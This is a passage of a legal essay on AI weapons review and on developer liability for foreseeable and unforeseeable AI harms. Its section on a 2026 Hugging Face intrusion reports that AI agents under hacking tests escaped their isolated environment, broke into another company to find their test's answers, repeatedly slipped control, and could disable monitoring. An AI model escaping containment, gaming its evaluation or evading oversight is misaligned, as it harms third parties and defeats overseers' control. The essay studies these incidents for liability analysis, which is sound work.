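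Under this restriction, a drone that has to come ten times closer examines a strip of ground roughly a tenth as wide, so it needs about ten times as many passes to search the same area. It is also easier to shoot down at 30 metres. Commanders will sometimes be tempted to ignore such a burdensome condition, which is a reason for engineers to build it into the drone's software where they can.

The matrix is of little use until the state decides how good a result has to be. Sanders and Copeland refer to the *Galić* case, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a reasonable belief that a target was lawful. They think a state might want a higher standard for a machine, and that what counts as reasonable for a machine needs careful thought. An engineer needs something more like a maximum error rate, and neither the case nor Article 36 provides one. Functional review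 therefore leaves open much the same question as the ICRC's word "sufficiently". Its advantage is that officials have to answer that question for each task before troops use the weapon.

### American and Australian rules

The United States deals with predictability mainly through its testing policy. The central document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires testing to ensure that a system functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The system must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek an operator's input. If its operating state later changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

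The directive also requires operators and commanders to have the training and doctrine they need to understand a system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The system's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". These rules address the ICRC's point that a commander has to know how a weapon can fail. The U.S. Department of Defense says senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless a specific exemption applies.

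The American legal review is separate and fairly traditional. McKee and Colclough, two US Army officers, described it in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025). Lawyers check whether a weapon is specifically banned, would cause unnecessary suffering or would have indiscriminate effects, as the ICRC's guide advises. If it passes, they assess any restrictions on its use and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

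A directive is easier to change than a statute. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Senators Coons and Reed proposed more durable rules in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would amend the US Code to set requirements for how the department reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and AI capabilities.

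Australia has brought more of the work into the legal review itself. The Australian Department of Defence instructs staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point in developing or buying a new weapon. A new or "materially modified" weapon needs a legal review before it enters service. In 2024 the Australian Defence Force added the functional review to its internal guide, and Copeland wrote that the force would try the new step over the following 12 to 24 months. The guide also lets a reviewer approve a weapon conditionally, by finding that its use is, as Buchan quotes it, "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

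Copeland also wants companies to address legal requirements before they make decisions that are hard to reverse. His "Lawful by Design" scheme would bring these requirements into early development and require bidders for Australian contracts to show how they had identified and reduced legal risks, Australian Defence Magazine reported.

It is hard to tell from published rules how strict reviewers are in practice. *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (The Conversation, 2026) welcomed the policy's commitment to Article 36 reviews but described it as more like a statement of intent. Governments have begun to describe their national practices to each other, as officials did in March 2025 at a meeting Australia convened in Geneva, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Participation was voluntary, and the governments most willing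 to describe their reviews may also be the most careful.

### When to review again

Buchan and Copeland both favour conditions but disagree about how often a system needs review. Buchan requires a new review only after a "material change" and explicitly rejects the view that reviewers must examine AI weapons continuously. For example, software that defends a state's networks would need a new review if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into their own networks. A change in the state's legal obligations would also require one.

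Other rules resemble Buchan's. McKee and Colclough explain that under US Army policy, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they modify a weapon and substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, distinguishes significant changes from minor ones that do not alter operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), suggest using that distinction for AI, although they admit the boundary is hard to draw.

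Copeland and the Australian guide call for review to continue for as long as the weapon is in service. Copeland divides the process into three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the state's obligations are, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before it is used in conflict, and afterwards monitor whether it remains so. Sanders and Copeland would let lawyers in the field assess small operational changes by building on the earlier review instead of repeating it. A larger change, such as the introduction of machine learning, might go to the highest level of government.

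How much the two approaches differ in practice depends on what has changed. For example, Buchan says a drone needs no new review when its manufacturer makes the airframe lighter to save fuel, because the drone's function stays the same. The US Army's test probably wouldn't require one either. Under whole-life review, someone would record the change and check that it had no legal significance.

That check could be worth making, because a drone that burns less fuel can stay in the air longer. If it can stay up twice as long, it has roughly twice the opportunity to make a mistake. Suppose the original reviewer thought one hour of searching was acceptable but did not write this down, because the fuel ran out after an hour. The lighter drone could then search for two hours without breaking any condition. Buchan's answer remains reasonable if the approval states the time limit, but not if it relied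 on the fuel running out.

Now suppose engineers retrain the drone's classifier, the part of the software that labels what its camera sees. McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario from a symposium in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the attacker's sensors stopped recognising them. An update might solve the problem within hours. The drone would still have the same purpose, but a classifier that recognises more tanks may also mistake more civilian lorries for them.

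Buchan's test leaves it unclear whether the retrained drone needs a new review. If only a change of function is material, the drone does not need one. If worse performance is also material, someone has to test the new classifier to find out. The US Army's phrase "anticipated effects" raises the same problem, and McKee and Colclough say the Army should consider when retraining requires a new review. Directive 3000.09 at least requires new testing. Whole-life review would also require a legal check of the results, probably a short one in the field if the results stayed within the limits the original reviewer had approved.

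Writers also disagree about who should carry out that check. McKee and Colclough worry that the Army's central legal office could not keep up with a war in which both sides constantly adapt. They suggest letting lawyers attached to units make preliminary reviews, or letting commanders in the region approve modifications to a system that headquarters has already reviewed. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. A workable compromise might be to give them a fixed set of tests with pass marks that specialists chose in advance. This would be faster than a full review but would miss any new kind of error that the tests did not cover.

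These rules are hardest to apply when a company delivers a model as a service and releases a new version. An army might use a general-purpose model to search intelligence reports and suggest targets, and the supplier might replace the model overnight with no change to the screen or the contract. Under Buchan's approach the software is a means of warfare, so a material change requires a new review, and the army cannot simply accept the supplier's assurance that the software complies with the law. But the army may not know what has changed, particularly if the supplier will not share its test data.

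Buchan does not discuss this case, but the burden Buchan places on technical experts suggests that if they cannot show that the new version behaves like the old one where it matters, the reviewer should treat the change as material. The Australian instructions would require legal review of a materially modified weapon before service, but an automatic update might bypass the formal decision points at which staff have to consult the lawyers. Under whole-life review, the army would have to expect updates from the start. Its contract could require advance notice, time to test the new version, and a right to keep the old one until the legal review was finished.

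American rules may not cover this update for a different reason. Buchan points out that the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not every other means of warfare. Software that only recommends targets might therefore fall outside its legal review. CSIS argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

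The tank scenario exposes another weakness in tests that require a new review only when a weapon is modified. Before anyone updated the classifier, the software was the same as on the day of its review, but the enemy had changed what its tanks looked like. Such a test would not yet have required another review. A state that monitors performance in the field has a better chance of noticing the problem. This is a strong reason to prefer whole-life review for AI, even though Buchan's test takes less effort and works well for hardware.

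Whole-life review becomes much harder if a system learns while in use. Each review would have to cover the system's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review, and every drone in a fleet might learn something different. A state could meet that requirement only by limiting how much the system could change by itself.

### Failures that nobody expected

Critics of conditional approval object that a reviewer can write conditions only for failures that somebody has thought of. A reviewer restricts the drone's use in smoke because tests revealed a problem with smoke. If nobody thought to test the drone near burning tyres or over a flooded field, the approval will not mention them. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* acknowledges that these weapons' complex software is hard to test comprehensively, especially because battlefields are so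 chaotic.

A reviewer can answer much of this objection by listing the conditions in which a system may be used, rather than those in which it may not. The armed vehicle could then operate only at low speed on stable ground in good weather, as it did when it passed its tests. Rain or rough ground might cause a failure that nobody had imagined, but that would not matter because the vehicle would not be used in those conditions. This makes the vehicle less useful, but a state that wants to use it more widely can pay for more tests.

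The reply works only if the list includes every feature of the surroundings that affects the system. Buchan's disguised school bus could drive past the vehicle in sunshine, on firm ground, while the vehicle moved at walking pace. The vehicle might still fire on the bus, even if the commander had followed the whole checklist and the conditions matched the tests in every recorded respect. An enemy also has a reason to look for features that are missing from the list.

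Restrictions that reduce harm whatever its cause offer better protection. The ICRC's limits on time, area and the presence of civilians do this, whether fog or a disguise caused the weapon's error. Buchan's suggestions of defensive use and direct human control would partly do the same. Where militaries can enforce such limits, as on a warship far from shipping lanes, the case for conditional approval seems stronger than the case for a ban. The limits are harder to enforce in a town, where militaries can rarely keep civilians out of even a small area.

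General-purpose software is even harder to restrict in this way. A model that summarises intelligence has no range or flying time to limit, and its mistakes can influence attacks anywhere. A state can limit the tasks staff use it for and require a person to check its output. The vehicle's reviewer could require a speed limiter, but these conditions depend on staff keeping to the permitted tasks and on the checker noticing errors that may look plausible.

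Conditions of every kind also depend on states to enforce them against themselves. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision, argued that national reviews were not enough to address the concerns about autonomous weapons. Buchan recognises that secrecy makes reviews inconsistent and leads outsiders to doubt that states conduct them properly. Article 36's summary of lessons from other kinds of regulation included involving independent bodies in enforcement and automatically reopening a review when new evidence of harm appeared. Reopening a review would address unforeseen failures, but only after they had hurt someone.

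## The view that developers answer only for harm they could reasonably foresee

When an AI system fails in a way no reviewer thought of and hurts someone, a court may have to decide who pays. On one view, the developer should pay only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Negligence law in America and England works this way, and so does much American law on badly designed products.

This view needs no new rule for AI. Tort law covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue, including negligence and product liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable, and observes that it is the only kind of American tort liability that clearly applies to them. It is unclear whether product liability applies, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

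### Judging care in advance

To win in negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm. American lawyers often explain the second step with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss the accident would cause. P and L are the estimates a reasonable person could have made beforehand. If nobody had reason to suspect a danger, P was as good as zero, and no precaution against it was worth paying for, however bad the accident turned out to be.

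English judges seldom write the formula out but often reason in a similar way. The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* won because the probability of harm, P, was so small. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after a hospital gave them spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The hospital had stored the anaesthetic in glass ampoules in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The Court of Appeal rejected the patients' claims because a careful anaesthetist in 1947 would not have known that this could happen. Denning, one of the judges, warned against looking at a 1947 accident through 1954 spectacles. A textbook had described the danger by then, so a hospital that made the same mistake in 1954 would have been careless.

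### Design defects

For products, the most influential American statement of the rule is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. A restatement summarizes case law, and courts may choose whether to follow it. Under section 2(b), a claimant must show that the product posed foreseeable risks, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided them, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

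According to the Institute's commentary, a seller is not liable under this section for risks that nobody could have foreseen, such as the human body's unexpected reaction to a new drug. But the seller must test the product reasonably before selling it, and courts will treat the seller as knowing whatever such testing would have revealed. The Institute applied a stricter rule to manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones, for which the maker is liable even if it took all possible care.

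Proving the alternative design is likely to be the harder part of a claim about AI. If a ladder collapses, an engineer can propose a thicker rail and calculate how much more weight it would bear. Someone who sues over a chatbot that encouraged a distressed user might propose a model that ends such conversations and directs the user to help. That model is easy to describe, but it is harder to prove how it would have behaved, because further training can change a model in unintended ways. The claimant's experts might have to build and test a modified version, and would probably need the developer's own model.

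Product liability also requires that the product was sold or distributed to someone. Ramakrishnan points out that it may therefore not cover harm from a stolen model or from one that a developer uses only internally. Negligence can cover harm in both cases.

### How much detail must a defendant foresee?

People can foresee almost any accident in general terms but none in full detail, so courts have had to decide how closely the harm a defendant could have foreseen must match the harm that happened.

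In the *Polemis* case of 1921, dockworkers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the ship burned. The English Court of Appeal made their employer pay because the fire was a direct result of careless work, although nobody could have expected a falling plank to start one. The Privy Council rejected that approach forty years later in the first *Wagon Mound* case, which concerned a burned wharf. Since then, a claimant in English law has generally had to show that the kind of damage was foreseeable.

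In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that a claimant need not show that the defendant could have foreseen exactly how the harm came about. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they went for tea. Two boys went in and knocked a lamp down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy, aged eight, fell in and was severely burned. The workers could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, but not that one would explode, and the court held that this was enough.

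Judges sometimes struggle to distinguish the kind of harm from the manner in which it happens. Within months of *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal heard *Doughty v Turner*, in which a factory worker had knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Anyone could have foreseen a splash. The lid caused no harmful splash, but a minute or two later an unexpected chemical reaction threw liquid out of the vat and burned a man standing nearby. The injured man lost his case because the court treated an eruption as different from a splash, although either would have burned him.

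The House of Lords read foreseeability more broadly in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council had left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, but it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal had thought the council could foresee only that children might climb aboard and fall through the planks. The Lords described the foreseeable risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and the boy won.

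American lawyers choose between such descriptions by asking what made the conduct careless. In a well-known example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. He was careless because she might have shot somebody, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

The victim may also have to be foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Cardozo, for the majority, held that the guards owed her no duty of care because nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to someone standing so far away. Andrews, in dissent, thought people owe a duty of care to everyone and that courts should deny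 liability for remote consequences at a later stage of the analysis. American courts still disagree about which judge was right.

These cases make it easier to sue over AI than the technology's unpredictability might suggest. Under *Hughes*, a developer that could foresee that its chatbot might encourage vulnerable people to hurt themselves can be liable even though it could not foresee which sentence the chatbot would write to which user. Similarly, if the maker of a target-recognition system could foresee that bad weather would make it misidentify vehicles, a court would be unlikely to care that nobody had thought of snow on an ambulance's markings.

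### The case for the limit

The main argument for limiting liability to foreseeable harm is that nobody can guard against a danger they cannot anticipate. The hospital in *Roe* would have behaved no differently in 1947 even if it had faced ruinous liability. Many people also think it unfair to blame someone who took every precaution a sensible person would have taken. This argument is weaker as a reason for denying the patients compensation, since they had done nothing wrong either.

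A second argument is that a company that has to pay for every harm its model causes, foreseeable or not, bears all the costs but receives only part of the benefit. For example, the developer of a model that helps people find weaknesses in software earns the subscription fees, but much of the benefit goes to people who have never heard of the model and whose bank is now more secure. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer facing liability without fault would restrict or withhold such a model even when it did more good than harm. A court deciding a negligence claim can take the wider benefit into account.

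This argument depends on how large the outside benefits are, which is hard to measure and which developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Liability without fault might also make developers think harder than negligence would about dangers that no one could later prove in court they should have known about.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when an accident could bankrupt them. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three levels of safety for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The first three columns below give Ramakrishnan's figures, and the other two follow from them. The developer's expected loss is small because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

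| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive measures are clearly best for the public. But if the developer is liable whatever it does, the basic measures are cheapest for it. Their cost plus the developer's expected loss comes to $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced measures and $205 million for the comprehensive ones. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care does not pay for the harm. If courts accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would choose them, because they would cost it only $50 million in all.

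Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would also encourage the comprehensive measures, but these figures do not support that. Those measures cost $200 million even if they remove all risk of liability, and the developer can still choose the basic ones for $60 million. If courts insisted on the comprehensive measures, a developer that cared only about money would do the minimum and risk bankruptcy. So the fault requirement helps, but it cannot make a company take adequate care over a loss forty times its assets.

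### Does the limit reward ignorance?

If a developer is liable only for harm it could foresee, it may prefer not to look for possible harms. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because AI systems sound human but often fail in ways that people do not. Developers could predict more of it with enough time and resources, but Rane thinks they currently have the least incentive to try. If a test finds a problem, a claimant's lawyer may later show the record of it to a jury.

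Makers can be liable for dangers they didn't know about if they should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. In the English case *Vacwell v BDH Chemicals* (1971), a chemical exploded on contact with water and killed a scientist. The supplier had consulted several modern reference books, which did not mention the danger, and had warned its customers only about harmful vapour. The judge held the supplier liable because older scientific literature, going back to 1878, described the reaction, and adequate research would have found it.

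American courts have reached similar conclusions. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and said their duty to test grew with the danger. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use.

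Hand's formula leads to a duty to test even when nobody knows what a test will find. Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that its new model has a serious fault that would cause $100 million in harm. A thorough test would cost $1 million, and repairing the fault would cost $10 million. Testing, with repairs when needed, would cost $1.5 million on average and prevent an average of $5 million in harm, so a reasonable developer would test.

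If only actual knowledge counted, the developer would save $1.5 million by not testing. If courts always recognised that it should have tested, not testing would cost it $5 million on average, so it would test. Real courts fall somewhere in between, because a claimant has to persuade them that a reasonable developer would have run that particular test. With these figures, testing is cheaper only if courts would hold a developer that didn't test liable more than 30% of the time. The rate could easily be higher than that in an established industry with standard tests. This is less certain for a new kind of model, when experts disagree about which tests are worth running.

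The reply therefore answers the crudest version of the objection, in which a developer does no testing and pleads ignorance. It is less effective when a developer runs the usual tests but avoids unusual ones that might reveal something new. Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence, accepts that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and concludes that liability after the event cannot be enough alone.

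The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with behaviour that no test would have revealed, because a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer had missed. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. On this reasoning, if a developer knows that its models sometimes do dangerous things for reasons it cannot explain, it has foreseen the risk that matters, even if it cannot predict what form the danger will take.

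Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing when a developer has good reason to expect some kind of serious trouble. But it makes foreseeability very broad, because almost any new technology may do something unexpected. The hospital in *Roe* could have foreseen that anaesthetics sometimes harm patients. If a vague awareness that something might go wrong were always enough, the limit would exclude very little.

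Claimants may not need to prove exactly what a developer overlooked. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that when an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault from the event itself, without examining the software. Ramakrishnan would let juries draw a similar inference when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care.

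### The chatbot cases

Courts have begun to face these questions in lawsuits over chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. Florida law recognises a duty of care when someone's conduct creates a generalised and foreseeable risk to others. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her negligence claim, but the ruling assumed that her allegations were true and decided only that the claim could go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company should have foreseen the boy's death.

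In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o before a competitor's model. If they can prove it, the allegation would help them show that OpenAI had constructive knowledge of the danger, because they could argue that the missing weeks of testing would have revealed it. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use", had caused or contributed to the harm.

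Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour, as distinct from a user's actions, by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. They may have good tactical reasons, since a jury might not sympathise with a company that released something it could neither predict nor control. In California, a statute in force since January 2026 also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they may still dispute foreseeability.

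### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that there were about 700 agents and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for answers to their test.

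California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with the claim of foreseeability if California means that OpenAI could foresee the kind of harm without knowing what any agent would do next.

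An OpenAI spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and had published a technical report and an independent one (the reports are mentioned in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An earlier Lawfare article noted that OpenAI's disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence or as a badly configured testing environment.

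California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may never apply the negligence tests. They are still useful for examining the word "foreseeable". If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence, the outcome would have depended largely on how the judge described the harm.

| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
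| A model under test causes some damage outside the test | Yes |
| Agents with hacking skills escape a test and break into another company's computers | Probably, and more clearly if OpenAI missed earlier escapes |
| Hundreds of agents cooperate for days to break into Hugging Face and find the answers to their test | Probably not |

OpenAI's lawyers would presumably prefer the last description, and *Doughty* gives them some support. But that description includes the manner of the attack, which is irrelevant under *Hughes*. The first description is too broad to be much use, since almost any accident during testing would fit it.

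The example of the child with the gun suggests that the middle description is right. Developers isolate hacking agents from the internet because the agents might otherwise attack somebody. If OpenAI's isolation was careless, it was careless because it left open the danger of such an attack, and such an attack happened. OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents is fairly good evidence that it had foreseen the danger.

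OpenAI probably could not rely on *Palsgraf* either. According to another article in Lawfare, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. An agent that can hack and has reached the internet endangers anyone with a connected computer. Helen Palsgraf was far from a parcel that looked harmless, but distance offers little protection online. Some judges might hesitate to recognise a duty to so many people. They could limit it to organisations that such agents had some reason to attack, but that would still include a company that might hold the answers to the agents' test.

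If the attack was foreseeable, Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness. Testing a model's hacking ability helps a developer find out what the model might do, and a duty to test would achieve little if every accident during a test made the developer liable. A court would ask whether stronger isolation and closer monitoring were worth their cost, given what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's remark about other labs could help it a little here, because courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care. But if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Common practice is also not always a sufficient defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry did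 not carry them.

Hugging Face might also lose for a reason unrelated to foreseeability. American negligence law allows recovery for injury to people and property much more readily than for purely financial loss. If Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of investigating the intrusion and reassuring customers, it might recover little, even for harm that OpenAI plainly foresaw.

Timing could affect California's evidence as well. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Losses before the attack would be strong evidence of what OpenAI should have expected, but later ones would show only what it should expect now. Timing also matters for OpenAI's discovery that internally deployed agents could disable monitoring, which Boone says was reported in October. Later evidence is more useful for the court orders California wants, which would govern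 OpenAI's future conduct.

Other developers have had notice too. Four days before California's suit, several non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control. One alleged incident involved an Australian government health database, and another a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has yet tested these allegations, and some of the incidents may prove trivial. But any developer whose agents escape from a test in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it. The developer would have to defend its precautions instead, as would a hospital that still stored its ampoules in disinfectant in 1954.

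## The view that developers answer even for harm nobody could foresee

If developers are liable only for foreseeable harm, people injured in unforeseeable accidents bear the cost themselves. Some scholars would instead make developers pay for the harm their AI systems cause, even if the developers were careful and nobody could have predicted it.

American law already treats a few activities this way. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If rubble hits a neighbour, the blaster pays, however careful the work was. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil thinks developing frontier AI is similar.

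Even this kind of liability covers only harm from the dangers that make an activity abnormally risky. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court rejected the farmer's claim because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting dangerous. A court applying this rule to AI would have to decide which dangers make AI development abnormally risky.

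### Why the developer should pay

The developer profits from the model and can buy insurance or raise prices so that its customers share the cost of accidents, while the injured person may never have used the model. This argument for holding the developer liable is stronger for lost earnings than for hospital bills, which taxpayers already share in many countries.

The developer can also learn the most about how a model fails, because it has the model, the training records and the logs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) says that economic analyses tend to find that developers can avoid harm at the lowest cost. Strict liability gives them a reason to run any test that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average, even if a court would not require it under negligence.

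Injured people can rarely prove what was knowable, because they would have to show what a careful developer would have discovered, perhaps through tests that nobody ran on a model that is no longer available. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) warned that unforeseeable failures might leave nobody liable, and proposed a compensation fund as a workaround.

Trout cites other arguments for the same conclusion. Anat Lior compares an autonomous model to an employee, whose employer pays for wrongs committed at work even if the employer was not careless. Another argument relies on the legal theorist George Fletcher's idea of non-reciprocal risk. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but someone blasting with explosives endangers neighbours who pose no comparable danger in return.

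### Weil's plan for uninsurable harm

Weil has the most developed proposal, which Harvard College (2026) summarised as strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. The insurance is meant to prevent a developer from risking harm that it could never pay for.

Some catastrophes would be too large for any insurer to cover, and the worst might leave no courts to hear a claim. Weil would therefore make developers pay for the risk before such a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller accident for which a court can award compensation, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, identifies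 that limit and the need to prove negligence as the two main faults in current law.

In simplified form, the calculation is:

punitive damages = (q × L) / p

where q is the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, and p the chance of the smaller accident. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $100 million, so the punitive damages are $1 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of paying $1.1 billion, or $110 million on average, which equals the expected cost of both dangers.

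A developer could reduce this bill by preventing only the smaller accidents. If a filter halved their probability but left the catastrophe just as likely, the average bill would fall to $55 million unless the court doubled the punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that liability might lead companies to eliminate the warning shots without much reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore apply punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

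The harder problem is that the court must estimate q, the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A claimant under Weil's proposal need not prove that anyone could have foreseen the accident, but the award still depends on this estimate. If one expert puts q at one in 100,000 and another at one in 100 million, the punitive damages could be $1 billion or $1 million. The larger award might also be unconstitutional, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

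*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also suggested paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That would need legislation, as would compulsory insurance.

Trout prefers a model based on nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer would pay without proof of fault, but only up to a cap, and victims would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. Insurers can price a capped loss more easily, but the cap leaves victims or the state with the largest losses, which Weil wants developers to take into account. The same article reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a separate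 problem.

### The European directive

Weil's scheme is still a proposal. The nearest law in force is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, text prepared for adoption) lists software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the rules and help courts interpret them, apply this to AI systems, even those used only through the cloud, and treat their developers as manufacturers. A substantial change through an update or continued learning counts as a new product release, so an assistant launched in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major update.

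Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have used these rules against OpenAI.

Under the directive, a product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning. The recitals add that a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

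The phrase "reasonably foreseeable use" reintroduces a foreseeability requirement, but it concerns what the user does. If a phone explodes during an ordinary call, the use was foreseeable even if the explosion was not. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, for example by a distracted worker or a child. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable danger in the instructions. An assistant that answers questions on almost any subject could have a very wide range of foreseeable uses.

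### Proof and updates

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Because that can be very difficult with complex technology, the directive lets a court presume some of these facts.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
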